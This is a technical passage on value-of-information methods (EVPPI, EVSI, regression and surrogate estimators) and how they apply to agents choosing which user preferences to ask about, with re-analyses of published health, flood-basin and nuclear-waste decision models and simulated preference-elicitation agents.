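5. Average those highest values, and subtract the average for the best single option.

The curve estimates the average utility given *p*, because the other parameters act as random noise around it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* illustrates this with a model of air pollution, plotting the number of strokes a policy would avert against the share of fine-particle pollution that comes from transport. The curve's height at a given share is the expected number of strokes averted if that share were correct, and the scatter around the curve is the uncertainty that would remain if the share were known.

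In the train booking, *h* has only two values, so the agent can average over the draws with each value instead of fitting a curve. Each average uses about 5,000 draws, compared with 10 or 100 in the nested method. The agent can reuse the same draws for *T* and *r*, so it needs 30,000 utility calculations in total.

The upward bias can return if the curves are too flexible. Suppose *T* could take any value, and the agent fitted curves through every point. The highest curve at each draw would then belong to whichever option happened to be best in that draw, and the estimate for *T* would again be €20.50.

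Straub and colleagues prefer a version in which the agent uses the curves only to choose an option, then scores that option with the utility it recorded for the draw:

EVPPI ≈ average of (utility of the option the curves favour − utility of the current choice)

This is safer because an error in a curve's height matters only if it changes which curve is highest. Such a change is most likely where two curves are close together, and there the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the best one.

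But it doesn't solve the problem of curves that pass through every point, which would still choose the option with the highest recorded utility in each draw. The agent can prevent this by fitting the curves to half of the draws and scoring the choices on the other half. No rule based on *p* alone can do better on average than the best such rule, so a bad fit can then only lower the estimate. In the extreme case, the curves for *T* would choose more or less at random, picking X in about 46% of the new draws, Y in 46% and Z in 8%. The estimate would be about −€3.42, so the error would at least be obvious.

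### A comparison on 28 parameters

Heath, Manolopoulou and Baio (2015), in *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value*, tested five methods on a model of whether to offer a flu vaccine. It has two options and 28 uncertain parameters. Besides nested Monte Carlo, the methods were:

- **equal groups:** sort the draws by the parameter, cut the list into groups of equal size, and take the best average in each
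- **change points:** cut the list only where the best option seems to change
- **Gaussian process:** a regression in which nearby draws have the most influence on the height of the curve
- **additive model:** a regression that builds the curve from short, smooth pieces

Here are their estimates for five of the parameters, in the model's monetary units:

| Parameter | Equal groups | Change points | Gaussian process | Additive model | Nested |
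|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinical probability (β₁) | 1.15 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| Quality of life lost in one health state (ω₁) | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Days off work | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Chance of taking over-the-counter medicine | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Vaccine coverage | 0.13 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Time per parameter | negligible | negligible | 2–4 seconds | negligible | about 55 minutes |

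All five methods ranked the same two parameters highest. The second, a loss of quality of life, is the kind of number that would be a reward parameter for an agent. The four fast methods had similar standard errors for the most valuable parameters. Nested Monte Carlo would take more than 25 hours for all 28 parameters.

The methods agree less well on parameters that hardly matter. The equal-groups estimate for over-the-counter medicine is eight times the regression estimates. Very small groups push the equal-groups result towards the EVPI and very large ones push it towards zero, so the analyst has to choose the group size carefully. The change-point method requires the analyst to judge from a plot how often the best option changes, which isn't practical for an agent that has to work unsupervised.

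Heath and colleagues treat the nested results as the "true" values, but these may be the less accurate ones for small EVPPIs. The nested estimate is between 0.05 and 0.07 for 16 of the 28 parameters, including several for which both regression estimates are zero or near zero. Every nested estimate is calculated by subtracting the same figure for the value of deciding now. That figure has an error of about 0.04, which would shift all the nested estimates together, as would upward bias. An agent shouldn't rely on small differences in any of these columns, but it would rarely need to, since it would have little reason to ask about parameters with such low values.

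For a single parameter, the additive model is the simplest good choice, but it becomes unstable with six or more parameters at once. A Gaussian process can handle more, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of draws, so doubling the draws makes it take eight times as long. In their other 2015 paper, Heath and colleagues speed it up by compressing the parameters into two dimensions and using methods from spatial statistics. Analysts can now use the free software package voi instead of programming these methods themselves. The tutorial *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* reports that voi uses an additive model for up to four parameters and a Gaussian process for five or more, and gives a standard error with each estimate.

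### Simulating the answers

To estimate the EVSI of a question, the agent simulates how a user with the weights in each draw would answer, and adds the answers to its table of draws as a new column. It then runs the same regression with the answer in place of the parameter. Strong, Brennan and Oakley (2013) proposed this method in *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* to avoid a nested calculation that needs many model runs.

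If 10,000 simulated travellers answer the earlier question about paying €100 to avoid a change of train, and answers are 90% correct, about 1,640 will say "yes". About 720 of them mind changing, and booking Z instead of X saves each of them €170. The other 920 answered wrongly, and booking Z costs each of them €30. The total gain is €94,800, or €9.48 per traveller. This matches the earlier result, but the agent only had to simulate answers, not use Bayes' rule. To evaluate 50 possible questions, it would add 50 columns, without recalculating any utilities.

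A series of answers is harder to handle. Ten yes/no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, which leaves about ten draws for each set. The nested example showed how large the bias can be with ten draws. The agent therefore has to summarise the answers, for instance as a best estimate of each weight, and regress on the summary. Health economists do the same with the results of simulated clinical trials.

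*Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently* (Kunst, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) compares four fast methods and reports that nested calculations could take weeks or months. All four methods start from the same kind of table of draws. One also requires the analyst to rerun the model for each estimate, and another requires a formula for the probability of every possible answer. The regression method additionally needs only simulated answers and a summary of them, which makes it the easiest to adapt to an agent.

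Another of the four, the Gaussian approximation, can show how the value of asking grows with the number of answers. It treats the prior as if it were already worth *n*₀ answers. To represent what the agent might believe after *n* more, it moves each draw towards the average:

new value = average + √(*n*/(*n*₀ + *n*)) × (draw − average)

If the prior is worth four answers (*n*₀ = 4), then after 12 more answers, each draw keeps 87% of its distance from the average. The agent then reads off the height of each option's curve at the new values. *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods* (Li, Jalal and Heath, 2023) shows that this method can be biased when utility isn't linear in the parameter, and adds a correction for the curvature. An agent with a linear reward and independent weights wouldn't need the correction. But the approximation is likely to be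 poor for one or two yes/no answers, because they can lead to only a few possible beliefs. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced a new way to estimate *n*₀.

*Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) applies the regression method to studies with missing data. An agent could similarly include "no reply" among the answers it simulates. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) extends the method to data affected by confounding, where another factor influences both the treatment people get and their outcomes. Agents that learn by watching people's choices have a similar problem, because someone may take the slow train when the fast one is full.

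### Preferences that are rare but important

Random draws are inefficient when the decision depends on a small minority of cases. Only 8% of travellers mind changing trains, and they account for all the value of learning *r*. A sample of 100 simulated travellers has about a 9% chance of including four or fewer of them. A share that low would probably lead the agent to ask about *h* instead, as in the earlier calculation.

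One remedy is importance sampling, in which the agent draws more of the cases that matter and gives each less weight. It could simulate 50 travellers who mind and 50 who don't, counting each of the first group as 0.16 of a traveller and each of the second as 1.84, so that the weighted shares are always 8% and 92%.

In a real problem, the agent doesn't know in advance which cases matter. Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub (2026), in *The Last Expectation*, use part of the sample to search for them, fitting a Gaussian process that predicts where the decision would change. They tested this on engineering decisions about whether to pay for maintenance that would rule out a failure. In an example with a known solution and five sampling dimensions, they used 50 of the 100 samples per estimate for the search. When maintenance was so expensive that few measurements would justify it, the typical error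 was 122, compared with 398 for evenly spread samples.

They also found that the choice of formula affects the error. The agent can average the gain from switching, or it can average the value of the best option and subtract the value of the current one. These are equal in theory, but in a finite sample one can be much noisier than the other, and which one is better depends on the cost of acting. Combining the two usually works at least as well as either. No method was best in every case, so an agent that estimates the value of many different questions should probably use a combination.

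### Rescoring stored policies

For an agent that plans over many steps, the expensive part is simulating its policies. But if the reward is linear in the weights, each policy needs only one set of simulations. Suppose an agent plans deliveries for a shop whose owner dislikes late ones. Let *w* be how much the owner would pay to avoid one late delivery, which the agent thinks is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €30. The agent simulates three policies for many weeks each and stores their average totals:

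| Policy | Cost per week | Late deliveries per week | Best when *w* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €300 | 10 | below €10 |
| B | €340 | 6 | €10 to €20 |
| C | €420 | 2 | above €20 |

A policy's score is minus its cost, minus *w* times its number of late deliveries. At the average *w* of €15, B scores −€430 and the other two score −€450, so the agent would choose B without asking. To estimate the EVPPI, the agent draws many values of *w* and recalculates the three scores for each, without simulating any more deliveries. This gives €13.33 a week. Even rescoring 200 policies with ten features for 10,000 draws takes only 20 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

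The list of policies will usually be incomplete. The agent might build it by finding the best policy for the average weights, then for each of a few dozen random draws of the weights. If it never found C, it would estimate the EVPPI at €6.67. As long as the list includes the best policy for the average weights, missing policies can only lower the estimate, because the value of deciding now is correct and the value of deciding with more information can only be too low.

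Without that policy, the estimate can be far too high. If the list contained only A and C, the agent would think the best it could do without asking was −€450, and would estimate the EVPPI at €30. Most of that €30 would come from replacing a poor policy, which the agent could do without asking the owner.

An estimate that is too low can still show that a question is worth asking. If the owner's time costs €5, the €6.67 estimate from the shorter list is enough to justify the question. But a low estimate can't show that a question is worthless, because a policy the agent hasn't found might make good use of the answer.

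The stored totals are estimates. If the agent has simulated each policy for only a few weeks, some policies will look better than they are, and with 200 to choose from, it will tend to pick those. It can correct this bias the same way as before, by using one batch of simulations to choose the policy for each draw and another to score it. If the agent is also unsure about something that affects the totals, such as how bad the traffic is, it needs new simulations for different values of that parameter.

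### When every draw needs retraining

Some agents get their policies by training a neural network on a reward function, so each new draw of the reward weights requires a new training run. Running 10,000 of these is infeasible for most systems. Training is also partly random, so two runs with the same reward weights can produce different behaviour. One run per draw is therefore not enough to tell whether policies differ because of the reward weights or because of randomness in training.

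Storing policies helps here too, since the agent can train networks on a few dozen draws of the reward parameters and score every network with every draw. A network that performs badly does little harm because another will usually score higher, and the estimate is still a lower bound if the stored policies include the best one for the average reward. If the reward is a neural network, there are no feature totals to store, but the agent can save examples of each policy's behaviour and score those with each version of the reward.

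Nartallo-Kaluarachchi, Ubaru and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable epistemic uncertainty decomposition in sequential generative models via polynomial chaos surrogates*, take a different approach. They study generative flow networks, which build something step by step and learn to produce each result with a probability proportional to its reward. In one experiment, the network chooses the ingredients of a chemical reaction, and the reward is the yield predicted by a model that has seen only 30% of the data. Training that model on different subsets gives different rewards. The method then has three steps:

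1. Train 50 networks, each on a different version of the reward.
2. Summarise the differences between those versions in five numbers.
3. Fit polynomials that predict the network's choices from the five numbers.

The polynomials are a *surrogate*, a fast substitute for training. They also give Sobol indices without further sampling, because each of their terms accounts for a known part of the variance. In a small test on arithmetic reasoning, the surrogate produced 10,000 sampled policies in 0.049 seconds, about 33,000 times faster than retraining 50 networks.

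In the chemistry experiment, the choice of additive varied 2.5 times as much as the choice of catalyst, and Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues suggest collecting more data about additives. But the surrogate is least reliable for the choice of additive. Its 95% intervals for that choice contained only 77% of the results from new networks, compared with at least 97% for the other three ingredients. Its polynomials have 56 coefficients, too many to estimate well from 50 networks. A Gaussian process predicted the choices much more accurately.

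Even a perfect surrogate of this kind wouldn't give the EVPPI, because it measures how much the policy changes, not how much the change matters. The variance is calculated on the logarithms of probability ratios. With two additives, a rise in the chance of choosing one from 0.001% to 0.1% therefore counts as more than ten times as large a change as a rise from 50% to 60%, although it hardly affects the average yield. As in the train example, Sobol indices suit prediction better than choice. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017) show how one regression can serve both purposes. The variance of the fitted values gives the value of information for an estimate, while the best fitted value at each draw gives it for a choice between options.

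To get an EVPPI from the surrogate, the researchers would need to calculate each policy's average yield under each version of the reward and compare it with the yield of the policy they would use without more data. The surrogate alone can't provide these averages because it covers only one sequence of choices at a time. The five numbers would also have to correspond to something people can find out. Each is a mixture of many predicted yields, so there may be no single experiment or question to a user that would reveal it.

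## Re-analyses of published decision models

Researchers can calculate information values for published decision models and check whether the original sensitivity analysis identified the right inputs. Most inputs are facts, but some models also contain quality-of-life weights or discount rates, which play the same role as an agent's reward parameters.

### A cancer model with five "sensitive" parameters

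In 1987, Plante, Piccirillo and Sofferman published a model for choosing a treatment for cancer of the pyriform sinus, which is part of the throat. The options were surgery, radiation and combinations of the two. The model measures survival in quality-adjusted weeks. If a patient's quality-of-life weight after radiation is 0.9, ten weeks in that condition count as nine healthy ones. With the best estimate of every parameter, surgery followed by radiation gave the longest quality-adjusted survival, 108 weeks.

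Plante and colleagues looked for thresholds on graphs, varying one or two parameters at a time. They concluded that the choice was quite sensitive to how much radiation after surgery improves disease-free survival. They also called it somewhat sensitive to four other parameters: the risk of dying from surgery, disease-free survival after surgery, and the quality-of-life weights for surgery and for radiation. Felli and Hazen calculated information values for the same model:

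| What the doctor learns | Share of the 108 weeks | Healthy weeks gained |
|---|---|---|
| All the uncertain parameters | 5.62% | 6.1 |
| Survival with radiation, and quality of life after it | 3.29% | 3.6 |
| Survival with radiation, and risk of dying from surgery | 2.95% | 3.2 |
| Any other pair, or any single parameter | below 2.7% | below 2.9 |
| Any one of the five "sensitive" parameters | below 1.2% | below 1.3 |

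The single parameter with the highest information value was the chance of disease-free survival with radiation alone, which Plante and colleagues had not identified as sensitive. But none of the graphs that Felli and Hazen list varied this parameter. A threshold analysis that included it might also have flagged it, which weakens the case as evidence for information value.

The result also depends on the distributions, which Felli and Hazen had to construct from the ranges and comments in the original article. They put 95% of the probability inside each parameter's plausible range and, for most parameters, spread the rest over the other possible values. The plausible range for survival with radiation was 1% to 15%, which left a 2.5% chance that the true figure was between 15% and 100%. If the probability density falls linearly to zero at 100%, the average within that tail is 43%. Survival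 that high would strongly favor radiation alone, so values outside the plausible range may account for much of the value of knowing this parameter.

Felli and Hazen also assumed that the parameters were independent. They argue that this doesn't affect their comparison for single parameters and probably doesn't for groups. The comparison is fair in that varying one parameter at a time also ignores correlations. But correlations could change the values themselves, as they did for the cottage with the sea view and the garden. A patient who would find life after surgery hard to bear may feel the same about life after radiation, in which case the doctor would learn something about both weights from one answer.

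Two of the five "sensitive" parameters, the quality-of-life weights, are preferences. Learning the weight for radiation is worth more if the doctor also learns the survival rate with radiation. Learning both is worth 3.29%, and learning any single parameter is worth less than 2.7%, so once the doctor knows the survival rate, learning the weight adds at least 0.6 percentage points, or more than four days of healthy life.

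Felli and Hazen describe values below 2.7% as marginal at best, although they leave the final judgment to the decision maker. That threshold may be sensible for judging whether a recommendation is robust, but it is too strict for deciding whether to ask a patient a question, which may take only a few minutes. Even if learning a weight is worth only 0.1% of the 108 weeks, that is 18 hours of healthy life, which easily justifies a ten-minute conversation.

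### False alarms and missed parameters

Felli and Hazen found the same pattern elsewhere. In 1998, they re-analysed three other medical problems to support their criticism of measures that ignore payoffs. They compared information value with the probability of decision change and with entropy-based measures. Their broader study, *Do Sensitivity Analyses Really Capture Problem Sensitivity?* (1999), found that conventional analyses typically overstate sensitivity. In the cancer model, they describe this as a high rate of "false sensitivity" and a low rate of "missed sensitivity".

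False alarms lead an agent to ask unnecessary questions, while a missed parameter leads it to choose badly without knowing that it should have asked. If the same pattern held for preferences, an agent using conventional measures would mostly err by asking too many questions. However, both error rates depend on the threshold set for information value. A lower threshold, which suits questions that take little effort to ask and answer, would turn some of the false alarms into justified questions.

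### A flood basin on the Danube

Planners in Bavaria have identified places beside the Danube where large basins could hold back floodwater. Straub and colleagues consider a simplified decision about whether to build one of these basins. According to an intermediate version of the project's model, the basin would cost €41.8 million and prevent €48.5 million of flood damage over 100 years, with future damage discounted at 2% a year. The net benefit is about €6.8 million, so the best choice without more information is to build.

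The model treats hundreds of quantities as chance, such as which sections of dike fail in a particular flood. Another 14 factors are uncertain because the modellers don't know the right values. Straub and colleagues give results for three of them:

| Uncertain factor | Sobol index | EVPPI |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage, as a proportion of direct damage | 0.34 | €215,000 |
| Height of the dikes | 0.05 | €200 |
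| Rate of flow through a broken dike | 0.01 | €0 |

The two measures give the same ranking, so an engineer with time to investigate only one factor would choose indirect damage either way. The measures probably agree because Straub and colleagues calculated the Sobol indices for the net benefit of building over not building. Anything that affects both options equally cancels out, as in a tornado diagram of the difference between two options.

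The Sobol index for indirect damage is about seven times the index for dike height, but the information value of indirect damage is about a thousand times that of dike height. The earlier formula for a choice between two options, which assumes normal distributions, explains the difference. The decision changes only if the net benefit is at least €6.8 million lower than expected. An information value of €215,000 implies that uncertainty about indirect damage gives the net benefit a standard deviation of about €5.1 million, so the probability of a reversal is about one in eleven. The ratio of the Sobol indices then implies a standard deviation of about €2 million for dike height, which reduces the probability of a reversal to about one in 4,000.

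Unlike the Sobol indices, an amount in euros also gives the engineer a limit on what to spend on further study. For this decision, a study of indirect damage is not worthwhile if it costs more than €215,000, and even a day's work on dike heights would probably cost too much.

Straub and colleagues then change the discount rate. At 1%, the net benefit rises to €27.7 million and the information values fall to practically zero, although the Sobol indices stay the same. The information values are highest at about 2.5%, where the costs and benefits of the basin are equal.

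The discount rate is the closest thing in this model to a reward parameter, since it sets how much the planners care about damage in the distant future, but it isn't one of the 14 uncertain factors. Suppose the planners thought 1% and 3% were equally likely to be the right rate. At 3%, the prevented damage would be worth about €35.6 million, or €6 million less than the basin costs. Averaging over the two rates, they would still build the basin, but settling the rate first would give them a 50% chance of avoiding that loss. Settling it would therefore be worth about €3 million, more than ten times as much as learning about indirect damage. An analysis that fixes all the preferences in advance can leave out the uncertainty that is most valuable to resolve.

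### A nuclear waste site that stays the best

Straub and colleagues found that, of the three Swiss sites considered for nuclear waste, Nördlich Lägern has the lowest risk of erosion exposing the waste.

The uncertain rate of rock uplift has a large Sobol index at all three sites, because faster uplift makes exposure more likely everywhere. But Nördlich Lägern remains the best site at any plausible rate, so learning the rate has no value for the decision. How deeply a glacier could cut into the rock at Nördlich Lägern affects only that site, and not enough to make either of the others better. Straub and colleagues found an information value of zero for every uncertain factor.

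An agent that got this result could stop asking questions, even though its estimate of the plan's outcome was still very uncertain. None of the Sobol indices could have justified stopping. But the zeros depend on the experts' ranges for the geological factors, and would be misleading if those ranges were too narrow.

The analysis also covers only erosion. Nagra, the organisation responsible for finding a site (and the employer of one of Straub's co-authors), assessed the sites on 13 criteria and also chose Nördlich Lägern. The calculation leaves out the relative importance of those criteria, which is the part of the problem most like a user's preferences. If another site had been better on cost or on disruption to local people, the weights on those criteria could have been worth investigating, even though the geology was not worth investigating.

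Straub and colleagues present both projects as illustrations, and Felli and Hazen present the cancer model the same way. These cases show that information values can differ greatly from other measures in real decisions, but not how often this happens, least of all for the small choices that people might hand over to an agent.

### The dispute over tornado diagrams

Health economists often use tornado diagrams to present their results, though the practice may be fairly recent. Andronis, Barton and Bryan (2009), in *Sensitivity analysis in economic evaluation*, examined 15 appraisals for NICE, the institute that advises on which treatments the National Health Service should provide in England, and found that tornado diagrams were very rare. By contrast, Taylor and Davis (2024), in *Tornado Diagrams Only Tell Us 5% of the Story*, found that all the recent NICE appraisals they examined varied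 one parameter at a time, and that the vast majority showed the results in a tornado diagram. The two reviews may not be directly comparable, because the earlier one covered only analyses by independent academic teams, not those by manufacturers.

Taylor and Davis object that most of the diagrams give results only for the ends of each range. When the range is a 95% confidence interval, readers see results only for two unlikely values. Taylor and Davis recommend adding results for intermediate values, such as every tenth percentile, and the thresholds at which the decision changes.

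The ends of an input's range can be especially misleading if the result doesn't rise or fall steadily between them. *Direction of impact for explainable risk assessment modeling* recommends accompanying the diagram with a curve for each input, and illustrates such curves with a standard test function. With the other inputs at zero, the function's second input contributes 7 sin²(*x*), where *x* usually runs from −π to π. The contribution reaches 7 within that range but is zero at both ends, so the bar has no length.

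Preferences can behave the same way. Suppose an agent heats a room to 20°C for someone whose ideal temperature is between 16°C and 24°C. The person is equally uncomfortable whether the ideal is 16°C or 24°C, so the result is the same at both values. The bar would have no length, even though the ideal temperature is the only thing the agent needs to ask about.

Another problem is the choice of ranges. Taylor and Davis found that only a small proportion of the appraisals used arbitrary ranges, but Andronis and colleagues had found that the source of many ranges was unclear. Some recent research articles also use default ranges. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of inavolisib combined with palbociclib plus fulvestrant*, on a treatment for advanced breast cancer, varies most parameters by 20% either way because data on their variability were lacking, and varies the more uncertain ones by up to 30%.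 If every parameter moves by the same percentage, the length of a bar shows how strongly that parameter affects the model's result, but not how uncertain the parameter is. A 20% rise can also produce an impossible value, such as raising a quality-of-life weight from 0.9 to 1.08 when perfect health is 1.

Probabilistic sensitivity analysis doesn't automatically solve this. *Cost‐Effectiveness of a Culturally Adapted Diabetes Self‐Management Education Program for Marshallese Adults* uses the same default of 20% to construct probability distributions where it has no measure of variance, so the resulting probabilities look precise but rest on an assumed range. Probabilistic analysis may also ignore correlations, as Andronis and colleagues found in virtually all the probabilistic analyses in their sample.

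Health economists often report the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it provides. A ratio of £20,000 can mean paying £20,000 more for an additional year of healthy life, or saving £20,000 by giving one up. Herring, Mladsi and colleagues point out in *A Novel Approach to Ranking Parameter Uncertainty in One-Way Sensitivity Analysis* that a tornado diagram whose bars show this ratio doesn't adequately identify the parameters that could turn one kind of result into another.

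Awotwe, Paulden and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, redesign the diagram to address several of these complaints. They convert health into money, using the amount the health service is willing to pay for a year of healthy life, and calculate the difference in net benefit between two options. They replace each bar with a probability curve for that difference. They fix one parameter at a series of values and simulate the others each time, accounting for correlations, to draw each curve. The parameter with the highest EVPPI goes at the top.

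One re-analysis examined two genomic tests for early breast cancer, with a probability, a cost and a quality-of-life weight as the uncertain parameters. If the health service will pay £20,000 for a year of healthy life, only the probability contributes to uncertainty about the decision. At £30,000 all three do, and the quality-of-life weight contributes the second most. As with the discount rate for the flood basin, changing one value judgment changes whether the others are worth investigating. An agent that learns how much a user is willing to spend may therefore need to recalculate which of the user's other preferences matter.

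Defenders of the traditional diagram argue mainly that the probabilities are sometimes unknown, as with a new drug's long-term side effects, and that giving every possibility an equal chance can produce contradictory decisions. Suppose an agent must choose between a direct train and one that is €30 cheaper but involves a change. It knows only that the traveller either doesn't mind changing or would pay €50 to avoid it. With equal probabilities, the change costs the traveller €25 on average, so the agent books the cheaper train. But if it lists heavy luggage and a bad knee as separate reasons for minding, there are three equally likely possibilities. The average cost rises to €33 and the agent books the direct train, although it has no new information. The diagram's defenders therefore consider it more honest to show an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each parameter and leave out the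 probabilities.

This is a good argument for using ranges, but not for ranking questions by how much they affect the value of a single option. The agent can use the same optimistic and pessimistic values in a diagram of the difference between two options. It still has to decide how pessimistic the pessimistic value should be, which is hard without some idea of what is likely. An agent is also rarely completely ignorant of people's preferences, since it can often learn from other users.

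Decision-makers also seem to find simple, non-probabilistic analyses useful. Andronis and colleagues report that most of the ranges quoted in NICE's policy documents appeared to come from such analyses. In interviews from 2003 and 2004, members of the appraisal committee said that simple analyses helped them see which parameters were critical to a decision. They also strongly supported probabilistic analysis, but some worried that it could understate the uncertainty if analysts included only some of the parameters. Andronis and colleagues suggest that the committee's reliance on simple analyses may stem from a poor understanding of probabilistic ones, or from the usefulness of simple ones, especially for identifying groups of patients who need a different decision.

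### What one patient's preferences are worth

A health model typically applies one quality-of-life weight per condition to every patient, and the weight's range usually describes uncertainty about the average. Most of the ranges that Taylor and Davis examined came from measures of observed uncertainty, such as standard errors and confidence intervals. Larger studies narrow these ranges but don't reduce the differences between patients. If weights vary between patients with a standard deviation of 0.2, a survey of 400 people measures the average with a standard error of 0.01, but a doctor who relies on that average will typically be wrong by about 0.2 for the next patient. A short bar for a quality-of-life weight therefore doesn't show that asking an individual patient is pointless.

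*Value of Information on Preference Heterogeneity and Individualized Care* (Basu and Meltzer, 2007) calculates the value of asking each patient about their preferences. Its measure, the *expected value of individualized care*, compares giving each patient the best treatment for their own preferences with giving everyone the treatment that is best on average. This is an EVPPI in which the probability distribution describes how preferences vary between patients. In the first train example, half the travellers valued an hour at £10 and half at £40. Even if the agent knew those proportions exactly, asking each traveller would still be worth £10.

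Basu and Meltzer apply this to 65-year-old men with prostate cancer in the United States. Finding out which treatment is the most cost-effective on average would be worth about $0.7 million a year, while finding out which is the most cost-effective for each man would be worth about $70 million. Finding out what is best for each man is the closest medical counterpart to an agent asking its user about preferences, and its higher value suggests that the published models discussed above may greatly understate the value of such questions.

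*The danger of applying group-level utilities in decision analyses* (1998) reports a similar result for men with localised prostate cancer. It put each man's own utilities into a published decision model and compared the recommended treatment with the one based on the group's average utilities. The average utilities misrepresented the preferences of 25% to 48% of the men, depending on tumour grade. Agreement between the two recommendations was at best 0.11, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average loss from misrepresenting a preference was as high as 1.7 years of healthy life.

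These figures depend on people's stated utilities being accurate. If errors in patients' answers cause some of the variation between them, the real differences are smaller and the gain from asking is lower, because some men would switch to a treatment that is worse for them. The research on the standard gamble gives reason to expect such errors. Doctors may also already take some account of their patients' preferences, which would reduce the gain further. Basu and Meltzer recommend that future studies allow for this.

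The gain also depends on who pays. Basu and Meltzer find that the value of individualised care almost disappears when the decision ignores the treatments' relative costs, as can happen when an insurer covers them. A booking agent may likewise ignore the price of a ticket if the traveller's employer buys it. The fast train in the first example saves two hours and costs £40 more. A traveller who values an hour at £10 gains £20 from it, which is less than the extra £40 the employer pays. If the agent ignores the price, it books the fast train for anyone who puts any positive value on time, so asking about that value is worth nothing. The question is worth £10 again once the agent includes the price.

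## Simulated agents that choose which preference to ask about

Unlike an analyst, who can take weeks to re-examine a published model, an agent has to pick a question while the user waits, learn from the answer and decide whether to ask another. Since about 2000, researchers have used simulated users to test rules for doing this.

### Three rules and one booking

Two of the rules are familiar from the booking with trains X, Y and Z: ask the question with the highest EVSI, or the one with the highest information gain. The third rule needs no probabilities. It uses *regret*, which is how far an option falls short of the best one for a person with particular weights. An option's maximum regret is its largest shortfall for any weights the agent considers possible:

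maximum regret(*a*) = max over weights of [ max *V*(*b*) − *V*(*a*) ]

*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose maximum regret is smallest. For the booking, the figures are:

| Option | Worst case | Better option | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | *r* = €200 | Z | €170 |
| Y | *h* = €10, *r* = €200 | Z | €195 |
| Z | *h* = €30, *r* = €0 | Y | €45 |

An agent that can't ask anything would therefore book Z. This caution costs travellers €14 on average, since Z is worth €210 and X is worth €224.

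To choose a question, the agent works out what its minimax regret would be after each possible answer. If it learned that *r* was €200, it would keep Z and have no regret. If it learned that *r* was €0, it would switch to X, which could then fall short by at most €15. If it learned *h*, it would keep Z either way, with a maximum regret of €30 or €45. With exact answers, the three rules compare as follows:

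| Ask about | Information gain | EVSI | Minimax regret after the less helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 bit | €0 | €45 |
| *h* | 1 bit | €7.50 | €45 |
| *r* | 0.40 bits | €13.60 | €15 |

EVSI and minimax regret both select *r*, while information gain gives a tie between *T* and *h*. If only one traveller in a million minded changing trains, minimax regret would still select *r*, but EVSI would not.

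### A shorter interview about prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues tested the EVSI rule in 2000. Their agent helps a pregnant woman decide which prenatal test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after the result. One of the two tests is more accurate and available earlier, but carries a higher risk of miscarriage. The agent starts with a prior over the woman's utilities, learned from other women's answers, and then repeats four steps:

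1. Find the best strategy for the average utilities.
2. Estimate the expected loss from stopping now, by drawing many possible sets of utilities and comparing this strategy with the best one for each.
3. If the expected loss is below a threshold, stop and recommend the strategy.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest EVSI and update the belief.

The expected loss in step 2 is the EVPI of the woman's utilities, so the agent stops asking questions when it would gain little from knowing them, regardless of how burdensome the questions are for her.

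For each question, the agent uses a standard gamble to ask whether the utility of one outcome is above or below a certain number. There are infinitely many numbers to choose from, but Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable one is always one at which two strategies tie. In the booking, for example, the agent would ask whether an hour is worth more than €22.50, where X and Y are equally good. The number of such points to check grows only in proportion to the size of the decision tree.

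They learned the prior from four fifths of their 51 utility functions, tested the agent on the rest, and rotated the groups. The database was too small to show how the utilities of different outcomes were correlated, so they treated them as independent. The results below are on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1, and the ranges cover mothers of different ages:

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
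|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Highest number of questions | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

Most women would answer questions about only a few of the model's 108 outcomes. The agent usually overestimated the loss from stopping, so it rarely stopped too early. But the threshold limits only the average loss. With the looser threshold, at least one woman would have received advice with a loss of more than a quarter of the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

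### Looking more than one question ahead

The agent in these tests valued each question as if it were the last. Boutilier instead treats the whole conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent can't see the state. Here the hidden state is the user's utility function, which never changes. At each step, the agent either asks a question, which has a cost, or makes its final choice, which ends the process. Leaving out the discount, the value of a belief is the larger of two numbers:

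- the expected value of the best option now
- the highest value, over all questions, of [ average *V*(belief after the answer) − cost ]

The second number contains the value of later beliefs, so it includes everything the agent might ask afterwards.

In Boutilier's example of questions that are useful only in combination, six outcomes form a ring. The user rates two neighbouring outcomes between 0.9 and 1 and the other four between 0 and 0.1. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the highly rated one. The agent can choose any pair, in which case the user gets one of the two at random, or a safe seventh outcome, which the user rates between 0.7 and 0.8.

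Without asking, the agent expects 0.75 from the safe outcome and 0.35 from any pair. Suppose it asks whether the user loves outcome 6. After a "yes", two pairs remain, and choosing one of them has an expected value of 0.725, still slightly below the safe outcome's 0.75. After a "no", four pairs remain, and the best has an expected value of 0.5. The agent would choose the safe outcome in both cases, so the question has no value on its own, and no other question does either.

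But if the answers are accurate, the agent can identify the right pair with two or three questions (2.67 on average), which raises the expected value by 0.20 to 0.95. At a cost of 0.02 each, the questions have an average total cost of about 0.05, well below the gain. At 0.08 each, a cost that Boutilier used in a different test, the total would be 0.21, so the agent shouldn't start. With the stopping rule from the prenatal tests, the agent would correctly recognize that it could gain something, since the EVPI is 0.20, but it would have no basis for choosing a question, because every question has an EVSI of zero.

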